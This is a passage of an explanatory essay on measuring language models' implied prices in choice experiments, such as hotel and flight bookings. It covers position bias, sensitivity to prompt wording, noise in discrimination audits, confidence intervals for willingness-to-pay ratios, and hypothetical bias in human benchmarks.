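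Five small models picked whichever hotel came first in 88% to 100% of tasks. Kireyev calls them position-locked and does not estimate their preferences. Twenty of the other 23 models responded clearly enough to both price and reviews to support an estimate of their willingness to pay for one extra review point. The lowest estimate is $68, for Gemma 2 9B.

GPT-5.4 and Phi-4 Mini resemble the invented assistants A and B. Their coefficients on the review score are nearly equal, at about 3.0 and 3.3, but their coefficients on the logarithm of price are −7.02 and −0.76. The tenfold gap between their prices for a review point, $107 and $1,071, therefore comes almost entirely from the price coefficients. The similar review coefficients don't prove that the two models give reviews equal weight, since each coefficient is relative to that model's noise. But noise alone can't explain the gap, because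 more noise would have shrunk both of a model's coefficients in the same proportion.

The GPT-5.4 family passes the same check. Estimated willingness to pay for one review point is higher for the smaller models, at $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. From the largest model to the smallest, the review coefficient rises from about 3.0 to 4.9, while the price coefficient shrinks from −7.02 to −2.47. Multiplying both coefficients by the same number could not make one larger and the other smaller, so the smaller models do favour quality over price more than the largest one does.

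Kireyev measures consistency by how well the logit accounts for a model's choices. Across all the models, its correlation with willingness to pay is −0.09, so consistency is a poor guide to whether a model favours price or quality. Models that rank higher on a public capability index choose more consistently (a correlation of 0.63) but show no detectable lean towards price or quality. With only about twenty models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The measure of consistency also depends on what the formula includes. A model that always chose the hotel nearest Times Square would look erratic, because the main formula leaves out the neighbourhood.

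A preference for hotel chains is closer to a bias than a preference for high review scores, which a guest may reasonably pay for. In the study, 11 of the 23 models preferred all five chains to an otherwise similar independent hotel, but only seven did once the formula took the neighbourhood into account. The largest coefficient is GPT-5.4's 2.17 for hotels in the Wyndham group. Because GPT-5.4 is also the model most sensitive to price, this preference is worth only about $77 on a $250 room, whereas the same coefficient in Phi-4 Mini would be worth over $700. These figures are rough because the brand and price coefficients come from separate fits. Ranking preferences by dollar value would place GPT-5.4's unusually strong preference for one chain below much weaker preferences in models that ignore price.

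The differences also affect what guests would pay. One task offered a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among the models that chose the three-star hotel, while Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 4B were among those that chose the four-star one. Across all the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

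The median model values a review point at $269, more than four times the top of the range for human guests. Kireyev suggests that part of the gap may exist because people spend their own money within a budget, while the models spend nothing. In one study of tourists, though, 28% belonged to a segment with practically no sensitivity to price, and dividing by a sensitivity that small would give them an enormous willingness to pay too.

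### One sentence in the prompt

Kireyev also reran part of the benchmark on six models with altered prompts. One version added a sentence asking the model to book for a value-conscious client, and another had the model reason in writing before it answered. The results for three of the models show that the prices depend on the prompt.

| Model | Prompt | Price coefficient | Review coefficient | Price of one review point |
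|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | −5.56 | 1.56 | $70 |
| | Value-conscious client | −2.01 | 1.73 | $215 |
| | Written reasoning | −2.01 | 0.30 | $37 |
| Phi-4 Mini | Standard | −0.80 | 3.25 | $1,020 |
| | Value-conscious client | −0.81 | 3.43 | $1,063 |
| | Written reasoning | −1.73 | 1.02 | $147 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Standard | −2.57 | 4.74 | $462 |
| | Value-conscious client | −1.75 | 5.24 | $748 |
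| | Written reasoning | −3.73 | 4.20 | $281 |

The client sentence raised the price of a review point in all six models. For Gemma 2 9B it tripled because the price coefficient shrank by almost two thirds while the review coefficient hardly moved. A weaker response to price is surprising for a client who cares about value. In the simulated shop of Allouah and colleagues, by contrast, a remark that the user was price sensitive more than tripled the price coefficients. Perhaps the models treated "value" as quality for the money.

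Written reasoning lowered willingness to pay for a review point in all five models tested with it. In Gemma 2 9B, it produced the same price coefficient as the client sentence but a review coefficient about one sixth as large. The fall from $215 with the client sentence to $37 with written reasoning therefore comes entirely from the smaller review coefficient.

Noise may distort even this breakdown. The logit explained Gemma 2 9B's choices much less well after the client sentence was added, so some of the fall in its price coefficient may reflect extra noise. If so, the underlying weight on reviews must have grown. This noise affects the two coefficients but not their ratio. Kireyev finds that the models' ranking mostly stays the same when the prompt changes, though for written reasoning the evidence is a rank correlation of 0.70 among only five models.

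### Unequal noise in discrimination audits

Audits of human employers can run into the same difficulty. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that a White-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. That number of years is also a ratio, the effect of the name divided by the effect of one year of experience. It would rise if employers became more biased or if they cared less about experience.

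James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a deeper problem in 1993. Suppose an employer calls back every applicant whose expected productivity passes a threshold, and all the applicants in an audit have résumés that fall one unit short. Whether they pass then depends on qualities the résumé doesn't mention, which average zero in both groups but vary more in one. If these qualities are normally distributed, 16% of applicants pass in a group with a standard deviation of 1, and 21% pass in a group with a standard deviation of 1.25. The audit finds a gap even though the employer penalises neither group. If the résumés are instead one unit above the threshold, the rates are 84% and 79%, and the gap reverses. In *Detecting Discrimination* (1998), Heckman concludes that audits can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

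In the language of choice models, the two groups differ in scale. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, shows how an audit can correct for this if its résumés vary in quality. The model is

P(callback) = Φ[(βX + γR − c) / exp(ωR)]

The function Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. X is a qualification, c is the employer's threshold, and R is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White ones. The penalty for being Black is γ, and exp(ω) is the size of the error for Black applicants relative to White ones. The method relies on the assumption that a qualification adds the same amount, β, to the expected productivity of either group. The analyst can then estimate β from the callbacks of White applicants and β/exp(ω) from those of Black applicants, divide the first by the second to get exp(ω), and solve for γ. If the résumés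 vary in several qualifications, this ratio should be the same for each, which is essentially the straight-line test of Swait and Louviere.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Neumark reads the weaker response as a sign of larger errors for Black-sounding names. His correction splits the raw gap of about 3 percentage points into a penalty of 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification, and an effect of the larger errors that offsets much of that penalty. If he is right, the original study understated discrimination, but the difference in the size of the errors was not statistically significant.

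The response may also be flatter because employers give Black applicants less credit for the same honours and skills, a possibility Heckman and Siegelman raised themselves. In that case, the correction would treat a form of discrimination as noise.

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to the ten field experiments they found with the necessary variation in quality, out of more than 80 since 2000. The four housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A loss of significance is weak evidence that discrimination is absent, because the correction greatly reduces precision. In Neumark's reanalysis, it raised the standard error of the race effect from about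 0.6 points to about 4.

### Do audits of language models need the correction?

The problem arises because a callback is a yes-or-no decision with a threshold. An audit that asks for numbers, such as the salary estimates Keita and colleagues collected, has no threshold and avoids the problem. A choice between two equally qualified applicants also avoids it, provided that both applicants' errors are symmetric, because the difference between the errors is then equally likely to favour either applicant, whatever the size of each error. The problem returns with three or more applicants, because the one with the most variable score is the most likely to score highest.

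Audits that ask a language model whether to interview a single applicant can also have this problem, even though the auditor writes everything the model sees. Neumark notes that researchers likewise control what employers see about fictitious applicants on paper. But if all employers saw the same résumé and reasoned the same way, they would all make the same decision, so a model of hiring needs another source of variation, such as differences between firms. For a language model, the variation can come from sampling, the wording of the prompt or the rest of the résumé.

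If a name changes how steeply the model's answers respond to qualifications, a gap that an auditor measures with mediocre résumés may shrink or reverse with strong ones. Labels can have this kind of effect. In the tests by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o's response to price was several times flatter when one product carried the best-seller sentence than when neither did.

An auditor of a language model can test every name at many levels of qualification, which an auditor of employers can seldom do. She can then compare the two groups' curves directly over the range of applicants the model will process in practice. This measures the whole difference in treatment without assuming that qualifications count equally for both groups. Neumark's correction is needed only to split that difference into a fixed penalty and a difference in steepness. Most audits of models could therefore omit the correction,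 but they would still need résumés that vary in quality.

### What to put beside the price

A table that compares models should show, next to each price-equivalent, how the model behaves when prices are equal and how it responds to price when the feature is absent. Both can be measured directly from observed choices, without separating a coefficient from its noise. The results of Buecheler and colleagues for headphones "recommended by audio experts" are enough to make such a table.

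| Model | Picks the recommended product at equal prices | Picks the dearer of two identical products (+10%) | Price-equivalent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% | 19.8% | 16.7 to 22.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35% | 8.4% | 4.0 to 10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0% | 14.0% | 12.0 to 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 18% | 4.0% | 4.0 to 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 1% | 1.6% | 1.1 to 2.0% |
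| Nova Micro | 89% | 44% | 1.9% | 1.7 to 26.0% |

The extra columns make some comparisons much more reliable. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both almost never choose the more expensive product, so the twelvefold difference in their price-equivalents probably reflects a much stronger bias in GPT-4o. GPT-4o also has a higher price-equivalent than GPT-4o mini despite responding more strongly to price, which also suggests a stronger bias. The gap between Haiku and Sonnet looks more like a difference in price sensitivity. Nova Micro's 1.9% is too unreliable to rank, because the model responds very little to price and the interval is very wide.

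These readings assume that a model responds to price in the same way in the control and in trials with the feature. For GPT-4o this holds only in part, so an auditor should also publish the share of choices at each premium so that readers can see the slope. A conjoint experiment can also give the feature's value in a second unit, such as rating points, and a measure of how well the formula fits each model. The table should include the exact prompt for every row. Where the experiment resembles a real purchase, it should also include the average price of what each model chose, because a model that ignores price can cost its user a lot of money even when no badge or slogan is present.

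## When a model's choices yield no valid price

Dividing one coefficient by another gives a number for almost any set of choices, including those of a model that ignores money or always picks the first option. The number is a valid price only if the choices meet four conditions. The model must choose by what the options contain, not by their position or the layout of the text. It must become less likely to pick an option as that option gets more expensive. It must trade features off against money, so that some price difference would change its choice, rather than follow a single rule such as "take the cheapest". Its choices should also stay much the same when the question is reworded.

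Reusens and colleagues ran their hotel experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro with enough prompt variants to check all of this. The human benchmark for their 240 dilemmas comes from *Determining guests' willingness to pay for hotel room attributes* (Masiero, Heo and Pan, 2015), which estimated what guests of a Hong Kong hotel would pay for the same six amenities.

### Swapping the two rooms

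The published coefficients cannot be divided directly, because the analysts first standardised each attribute. A coefficient therefore gives the effect of one standard deviation (SD), not of one dollar or one harbour view. To get back to money, one divides each coefficient by the SD of its attribute:

price of a feature = (feature coefficient / SD of feature) / (−price coefficient / SD of price)

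For Llama, the coefficient is 0.53 for a harbour view and −1.17 for the price. Each of the 480 possible rooms appears exactly once, so we can calculate the standard deviations (SDs) from the design. Half the rooms have a harbour view, which gives an SD of 0.5, and five equally common prices from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 give an SD of HK$565.7. The view is worth (0.53 / 0.5) / (1.17 / 565.7), or about HK$512 a night. The paper's figure is HK$511, calculated from unrounded coefficients.

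Reusens and colleagues then repeated all 240 dilemmas with the two rooms swapped, so that option A became option B. Each cell in the table gives two figures in Hong Kong dollars a night, the first from the original order and the second from the swapped order.

| Amenity | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 | 771 |
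| One floor higher | 8, 28 | 11, 4 | 11, 11 | 22 |
| Hotel club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325, 517 | 304, 211 | 165, 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287, 1,259 | 377, 378 | 128, 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 | 122 |

Gemini's prices mostly hold up. Llama's price for the view falls by more than 60%, and GPT-4o's triples. (The HK$193 fits a view coefficient of 0.28, which the paper prints beside the floor. If the printed labels were right, the view would be worth about HK$363, still a large drop.)

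Llama also strongly favours option A, whichever room it is. The fitted constant implies that it would pick A 88% of the time if the two rooms were identical. Being option A is worth roughly HK$960 in the first run and HK$660 in the second, more than the view is worth in either. Including a constant removes this bias from the other coefficients only if position adds a fixed amount to the score. If the second room's features also have less effect on Llama's choices, its prices for amenities will be off as well. Some of the change in prices between runs may be imprecision, since 240 choices is a small sample and the paper reports no uncertainty intervals for its prices.

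Some conclusions hold in either order. All three models rank club access first and value it well above the human figure, while the human guests rank the view first. The human figures are also limited, because they come from hypothetical choices about one hotel. Reusens and colleagues use them only to give a sense of scale.

Llama's HK$1,874 for club access also lies outside the tested range, since the cheapest and dearest rooms are only HK$1,600 apart.

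### Changing the wording

The prompt explains that the hotel club "includes extra services such as breakfast and evening cocktails". When the researchers deleted that explanation, the price of club access fell by almost half on average in all three models. When they added a passage about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view, the price of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama.

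These results are weaker evidence of instability than they seem, because a model that isn't told about the breakfast and cocktails should be willing to pay less for the club. Reusens and colleagues ran a fairer test, using three paraphrases that changed the phrasing but kept the facts. Gemini's prices stayed close together, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some were negative.

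Translating a question can also change a model's price, even though the facts stay the same. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide whether a user should accept money for an inconvenience, such as waiting longer for an appointment. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined the price as the amount at which a model accepts half the time. For an hour's wait, Llama 3.3 70B's price was €0.96 in English, €1.72 in Dutch, €6.14 in French and above €1,000 in Chinese. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was €11 in English and €30 in Dutch. The cost of living doesn't explain differences this large. Llama's differences are also surprising because its price had barely moved when the researchers changed the type of appointment, mentioned the user's gender or put the question in the first person.

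The most extreme test makes only changes that a reader couldn't see. The current version of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), which covers newer models than the original, tests four open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) on a choice between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 92% to 59%. Mohammadi chose these two cases to show what can happen, so they aren't evidence of how often such shifts occur.

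To find out what an answer depends on, Mohammadi replaces every word of the question with an underscore, restores the words one at a time in random order, and records how much each one changes the log-odds of answering "A". A word's average effect over 1,000 orders estimates its Shapley value, which is its share of the combined effect under a rule from game theory. In the median flight question, the two prices and two travel times received 9% of the credit for Muse Glimmer and 38% for Gemma 4 31B, the highest share among the four models. The answer instruction and the other words received the rest.

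These shares make the models look less responsive to price and travel time than they are. The prices and times are only 4 of the 49 pieces of the question, so they would get 8% if every piece counted equally. When Mohammadi treated all the other words as a single piece, the median share for Qwen 3.8 27B rose from 19% to 65%. Shapley values also average over many nearly empty prompts, where a lone "$200" among underscores means little. In the complete question, removing one price or travel time moved Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, several times what that item's Shapley value suggests. In all ten questions where one flight was better on price or travel time and no worse on the other, every model chose the better flight with a probability above 90%.

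In an appendix to the same paper, Mohammadi made ten small edits to the flight question, such as writing "is priced at" for "costs", and computed the value of an hour saved for all 1,024 combinations. The value ranged from $47 to $86 for Muse Glimmer, but stayed between $44 and $65 for the other three models. So the probabilities can change a lot while the price changes much less. We would expect this if an edit mostly makes a model favour one answer letter, or changes how consistent all its choices are.

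A stable price can still be invalid if the model counts advantages instead of weighing amounts. The fares in this experiment differ by $150 and the travel times by three hours, so a model that gave "cheaper" and "faster" equal weight, whatever the amounts, would produce a price of exactly $50 an hour. With the original wording, the four models' prices are $51, $51, $55 and $61. In the hotel and smartphone questions, equal weights would give $15 a mile and 78 cents a gigabyte, and the models' figures run from $12 to $17 and from 68 to 98 cents. Mohammadi points out that the formula does not force this result, but it is what one would see if the models were counting advantages, and two levels per attribute are too few to show whether they are. Adding a $900 flight would help to test this, because a model that counts advantages would be as ready to pay $900 as $350 to save three hours.

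### A business trip and a student budget

An assistant usually knows something about its user. In one condition, Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room in the experiment. GPT-4o's rose to HK$12,730 and Llama's to HK$9,746. Among the human guests, business travellers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travellers at HK$411.

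Gemini's other five prices also rose, by factors of 26 to 131, probably because all six are divided by the same price coefficient, which has shrunk almost to zero. This is not clearly a fault, since an assistant has little reason to consider price if the company pays for everything and wants comfort. HK$92,562 is a poor way to express that the model now largely ignores price. The human business travellers are a poor comparison because they may not have assumed that their employer had no budget limit.

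The researchers then added three past choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room. Gemini's price coefficient became positive, apparently because the model now treated a high price as a sign of comfort, and the prices of all six amenities turned negative. Taken literally, these prices mean that Gemini would pay to avoid every amenity, when it had in fact begun to prefer expensive rooms. A small change in the price coefficient can cause this reversal. If a feature's coefficient is 1 and the price coefficient goes from −0.001 to −0.0001 and then to +0.0001, the feature's price goes from $1,000 to $10,000 and then to −$10,000, even though the last two prices describe nearly the same behaviour.

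The opposite failure appeared when the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, and Gemini always chose the cheaper room. A logit cannot be fitted to such choices, a problem known as perfect separation. A larger price coefficient always raises the predicted probability of each observed choice, from 95% to 99% to 99.9% and so on, so no value fits best.

The choices are still informative. Room prices were HK$400 apart, so if Gemini took the cheaper room even when the more expensive one was better in every other way, all the amenities together were worth less than HK$400 to it. About one in five random pairs should also have had equal prices, and those choices could show which amenities Gemini prefers, though not what it would pay for them.

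Llama and GPT-4o also took the cheapest room in more than 95% of the student's dilemmas, but not all, so the software returned prices. Fewer than 12 of the 240 choices went against the lowest price, and the exchange rate between money and amenities depends on those few. Llama's price for club access was −HK$190. The price coefficient has the right sign, and the negative figure comes from the amenity's own coefficient. A reader could not distinguish this case from Gemini's from a table of prices alone.

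### What is random at temperature zero?

Reusens and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the error term represents whatever the formula omits. For example, a high floor might influence Llama's choices more when the room faces the harbour, but the formula has no term for that combination.

The paper describes these errors as independent and normally distributed. The logit model assumes Gumbel errors, while normal errors lead to the probit model. This mistake hardly affects the prices, because the two models' curves have almost the same shape after rescaling, and the scale cancels in the ratio that gives each price. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because a formula that omits an interaction will be wrong in a similar way in every dilemma where that interaction occurs.

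A standard error from such data therefore estimates only how far a price might move with another 240 dilemmas built from the same rooms, not how far it might move with a different wording or order. In a second set of dilemmas, Gemini's prices stayed close to those from the first set, except for the price of the floor, while Llama's prices for the view and the floor changed considerably.

If a model at temperature zero followed the weighted sum exactly, its choices would be perfectly separated and the logit would fail, as it did for the student. Estimation works only because the model's choices deviate somewhat from the weighted sum. Gemini's price coefficient is large (−13.25, against −1.17 for Llama) partly because the weighted sum explains nearly all of its choices. One way to avoid perfect separation is to sample at a higher temperature, and ten runs at 0.7 gave prices similar to those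 at zero. Another is to read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from an open-weight model, as Mohammadi does, which makes the choices unnecessary.

### When more money makes an offer worse

A price is also valid only if the model treats the payment purely as money. Cedro and colleagues included offers with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. Each of the six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B) tended to reject or undervalue such offers in at least one scenario. When asked why, the models often replied that free money was suspicious. People react in the same way when they suspect a hidden catch, so the refusals may come from reading too much into the offer. Even so, if a model treats a payment as a warning sign, the amount it requires reflects both the wait and whatever it suspects.

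Some models also turned down round sums. DeepSeek-V3 tended to reject offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 for waiting, although it accepted amounts just below and above them. Llama did the same when the inconvenience was a delayed meal. Cedro and colleagues find the price by fitting a smooth rising curve to the answers. The curve doesn't show these rejections, but their plots of the raw acceptance rates do.

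When the models reasoned in writing before answering, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stopped refusing free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude refused it less often. The reasoning also lowered the price of an hour's wait in all six models and made the boundary between acceptance and refusal noisier. All six are now old, and current models, which usually reason before they answer, may behave differently.

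### Repairing the ratio

Some of these failures are statistical, and economists have studied the worst of them, a price coefficient close to zero, for decades. The standard delta-method confidence interval treats willingness to pay, which is a ratio of two coefficients, as roughly linear in them. The interval is therefore always finite and symmetric, even when the data barely show that price matters.

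The Krinsky-Robb method is a common alternative. It draws many pairs of coefficients from their estimated joint distribution, divides one by the other in each pair, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) gives an example in which both coefficients equal 1 and each is only just significant. Their ratio is 1, with a delta-method interval from 0 to 2 and a Krinsky-Robb interval from about −0.5 to 4.3. The standard deviation of the simulated ratios does not converge as the number of draws increases. It was 0.8 with 100 draws, 24 with 1,000 and over 12,000 with 100 million, because the price coefficient, which is the denominator, is occasionally drawn almost exactly at zero.

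Fieller's method admits that the data may set no upper limit. Write δ for the estimated effect of the feature and λ for the estimated price sensitivity. The interval contains every price w that satisfies

(δ − wλ)² ≤ 1.96² × Var(δ − wλ)

These are the prices at which the data do not clearly rule out an exact tie. If λ is not clearly different from zero, the condition holds however large w becomes, so the interval in Carson and Czajkowski's example runs from zero to infinity. This interval accurately describes what the experiment found, even though it looks useless in a table.

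Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, simulated data sets and found that the delta, Fieller, Krinsky-Robb and bootstrap methods were all reasonably accurate in most cases and gave similar results. Carson and Czajkowski reply that most such simulations assume a strongly significant price coefficient, which is the easy case. They cite an old rule that the delta method is safe only if the price coefficient is at least 8.75 times its standard error. An auditor of language models can often reach that threshold by collecting more choices, unless the model ignores price.

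Their own solution is to write the price sensitivity as exp(d), which can never be zero or negative. If the estimate already had the right sign, the price stays the same and only the interval changes. They acknowledge that the price can still be enormous. This constraint also builds in the assumption that a higher price is unwelcome. Economic theory supports that assumption for human shoppers, but whether it holds for a model spending someone else's money is one of the things the audit is supposed to test. The constraint would have hidden Gemini's preference for expensive rooms.

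Another approach is to estimate the price directly, by writing the score as

V = λ × (w × feature − price)

so that w is already in dollars. Economists call this estimation in willingness-to-pay space. For a single model and prompt it changes nothing of substance, since, as course notes from the Choice Modelling Academy (2025) point out, the two versions are mathematically equivalent when the coefficients are fixed. They differ when tastes vary and the analyst has to assume a shape for that variation. Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, found that assuming a distribution for the coefficients fitted their data better, but that assuming one for the prices gave more reasonable prices. The choice would matter for an auditor who pools many models, or many wordings of one prompt, and wants to describe the spread of their prices.

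The best remedy is often to report a bound. In the hotel study, club access is worth more than HK$1,600 to all three models on the business trip and less than HK$400 to Gemini with the student. Neither bound relies on behaviour outside the tested range. Bounds should not be averaged as if they were exact prices. Cedro and colleagues report an average price of €252.72 for Mixtral across their four scenarios, but they count "above €1,000" for a painful electric shock as exactly €1,000, and this one entry accounts for nearly all of the average.

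An auditor can also choose not to report a price. Mohammadi reports a ratio only if the price coefficient is negative and at least twice its standard error in magnitude. For Muse Glimmer and smartphones, 185 of 2,048 wordings failed this test. Auditors should report the number of failures alongside the median, because the excluded wordings are those in which price had the least clear effect.

### Instability as a result

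An auditor who finds no stable price has still arguably learned something about the model. Survey researchers treat the effect of wording as a nuisance because they want to know a person's underlying taste, but it matters to an auditor because the text an assistant happens to receive changes what it books for the user. If a hotel can double the value an assistant places on its club by mentioning breakfast and cocktails, or if an assistant values an hour of the user's time a thousand times as highly in Chinese as in English, those differences will affect how it treats people.

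The reply is right to the extent that the choices themselves change, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much they do. If a harbour room costs HK$400 more than an otherwise identical city room, Llama's coefficients imply that it picks the harbour room 56% of the time in the original order and 35% in the swapped one, leaving aside its tendency to pick option A. The fall from HK$511 to HK$193 therefore changes many bookings. For Gemini on the business trip, a club price of HK$20,000 would have led to almost the same bookings as HK$92,562. The largest price gap in the experiment offsets 8% of the club's appeal at HK$20,000 and 2% at HK$92,562, so the model takes the room with the club either way. Before calling a model unstable, an auditor should check how many choices changed. The same check is needed for the exchange rates between human lives that researchers have inferred from models' choices.

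When a model's choices flip with the wording, an auditor can report the spread across wordings instead of a single price. Mohammadi inserted the word "only" before the $200 fare in all 1,024 versions of the flight question. In the original wording, this raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. An auditor who tested no other wording would have reported a bias and perhaps put a price on it. But the word raised the probability in just 347 of the versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

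## What marketing science shows about stated prices and real ones

Even if a price stays the same however the question is worded, we can call it a deviation only after comparing it with a benchmark, usually what people would pay. Most of the human figures come from surveys in which nobody pays anything. A respondent who says that an extra square metre is worth $20 a month doesn't have to pay the $20, and people often state higher amounts when they won't have to pay. Economists call the gap between stated and actual willingness to pay hypothetical bias.

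The bias can be large enough to change the result of an audit. The assistant valued an extra square metre at $12, which was $8 less than the user's $20. If the $20 came from a survey and is 21% too high, the user's real figure is about $16.50 and the deviation shrinks to $4.50. When a model's price is above the human one, as with a hotel review point, the correction increases the deviation.

### How far people overstate

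Researchers measure hypothetical bias by asking people what they would pay for something and then selling it, either to the same people or to a similar group. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. Stated values were on average 2.6 times the actual ones, but a few extreme ratios, including one of 25, raised that average. The median ratio was only 1.35. The overstatement grew with the amount of money involved.

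Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that people overstated what they would pay by an average of 21% across 115 comparisons, which excluded public goods such as nature conservation. In 16 of these comparisons, people stated less than they really paid. For everyday goods, their simplified model predicts an overstatement of 9% when researchers ask for a price directly and 19% when they infer it from choices, as in conjoint analysis. For specialty goods, which people search hard for, the figures are 28% and 40%.

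Auditors tend to take their human prices from conjoint surveys, so it matters whether conjoint analysis really is the less accurate method. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in "choice-based" questions, but this does not necessarily contradict Schmidt and Bijmolt, because the two analyses classify questions differently. A question such as "Would you pay $10 for this?" counts as choice-based for Murphy and colleagues and as direct for Schmidt and Bijmolt.

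The extra 10 points for conjoint analysis may also come partly from a change of method. Schmidt and Bijmolt had 30 comparisons in which the hypothetical price came from an indirect method, but only nine comparisons in their whole data set used an indirect method for the real price. So in at least 21 of the 30, the real price came from a direct method such as an auction, and part of the gap could reflect the difference in method rather than the absence of real money. Murphy and colleagues excluded comparisons that mixed methods for this reason.

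### Making a choice count

Researchers can reduce the bias by giving respondents' answers real consequences. *Incentive-aligned Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) reports a conjoint experiment on dinner specials, run in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Some diners made hypothetical choices, while others knew that one of their choices would be binding. The researchers then used each group's answers to predict a further choice. The diner's actual choice was among the top two predictions 59% of the time in the binding group and 26% in the hypothetical group. In a second study with snacks, the figures were 36% and 16%.

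The diners whose choices were binding were also more sensitive to price, which suggests that much of the bias in conjoint surveys comes from respondents caring less about imaginary money. Such respondents will seem willing to pay more for everything, as Phi-4 Mini did with hotels. If this were the only effect, every human price would be too high by the same factor, and the ranking of the features would still be right. But Ding and colleagues also found that tastes varied differently between people when the choices were binding, so a single correction factor may not suit everyone.

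Binding choices are hard to arrange when most of the products in a survey do not exist. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) introduced a method that needs only one real product. The researcher uses a participant's conjoint answers to estimate the most she would pay for that product, and draws a price at random. She must buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than the estimate, and can't buy otherwise. Her answers therefore affect whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by answering truthfully. Suppose the product is worth $30 to her. If she answers as if it were worth $40, she may have to buy it for more than $30. If she answers as if it were worth $20, she may miss a chance to buy it for less than $30. In a test with an iPod package, this procedure predicted purchases substantially better than a standard conjoint survey.

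It is not obvious what would make a choice binding for a model. An auditor could pick one of an assistant's choices at random and carry it out with real money, but the user would pay and the assistant would lose nothing. The auditor can still reproduce the trade-off by giving the assistant a fixed budget for a whole trip, so that a more expensive hotel leaves less for the flights and meals the user also asked for. The auditor can also run the test in a working booking tool instead of asking survey questions, because the aim is to measure what the assistant actually buys.

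Binding choices would probably be more useful when the user makes them. After an assistant has made a real purchase, an auditor could use Ding's random price to measure how much the user would pay to exchange it for the alternative. That amount would measure the user's loss in their own money, which a price-equivalent does not do.

### What buyers would pay and what sellers can charge

Even when people honestly state what they would pay for a feature, its market price also depends on production costs and competition. If everybody would pay $40 more for a camera with a swivel screen, but any manufacturer can add one for $5, competition will push the extra charge down towards $5. A manufacturer with a patent on the screen can charge more than $5 extra, but its rivals will cut their prices in response.

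The flats show how large the difference can be. Suppose two landlords own identical flats that cost them $800 a month to provide, and every tenant rents whichever of the two the assistant picks. Each landlord wants to maximise profit per prospective tenant, which is (rent − cost) × share, where share is the probability that the assistant picks that flat. With the logit formula and a price sensitivity of λ, the best rent satisfies

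rent − cost = 1 / [λ × (1 − share)]

When neither flat has a badge, each has a share of one half. With λ = 0.005, both landlords charge $1,200, which is $400 above their costs. If one landlord then buys a badge with a price-equivalent of $40, solving the two landlords' equations together gives rents of about $1,214 for the flat with the badge and $1,187 for the other. The $27 difference is smaller than the badge's price-equivalent, and the average tenant pays only about 90 cents more than before. The badge's main effect is to move about $13 per prospective tenant from one landlord to the other. This market is very simple, but it shows that a price-equivalent can be far larger than what a bias costs the people who use the assistant.

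Allenby, Brazell and colleagues (2014), in *Valuation of Patented Product Features*, propose doing this calculation with real data. They estimate demand from a conjoint survey, add information about costs and competitors, and find the prices at which no firm could gain by changing its own price. They do this with and without the feature, and take the change in the firm's profit as the feature's value. Their example is a swivel screen on a digital camera. In a companion article, *Economic Valuation of Product Features* (2014), they conclude that the usual willingness-to-pay calculation can greatly overestimate what a feature is worth.

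This method needs a more realistic survey than most audits use. Respondents must have the option of buying nothing, and the main competing brands must be among the choices. The survey should also cover the important features, not just the one in dispute. Otherwise respondents may focus too much on that feature, or assume that an expensive product has other advantages not listed in the survey.

### A defective switch in court

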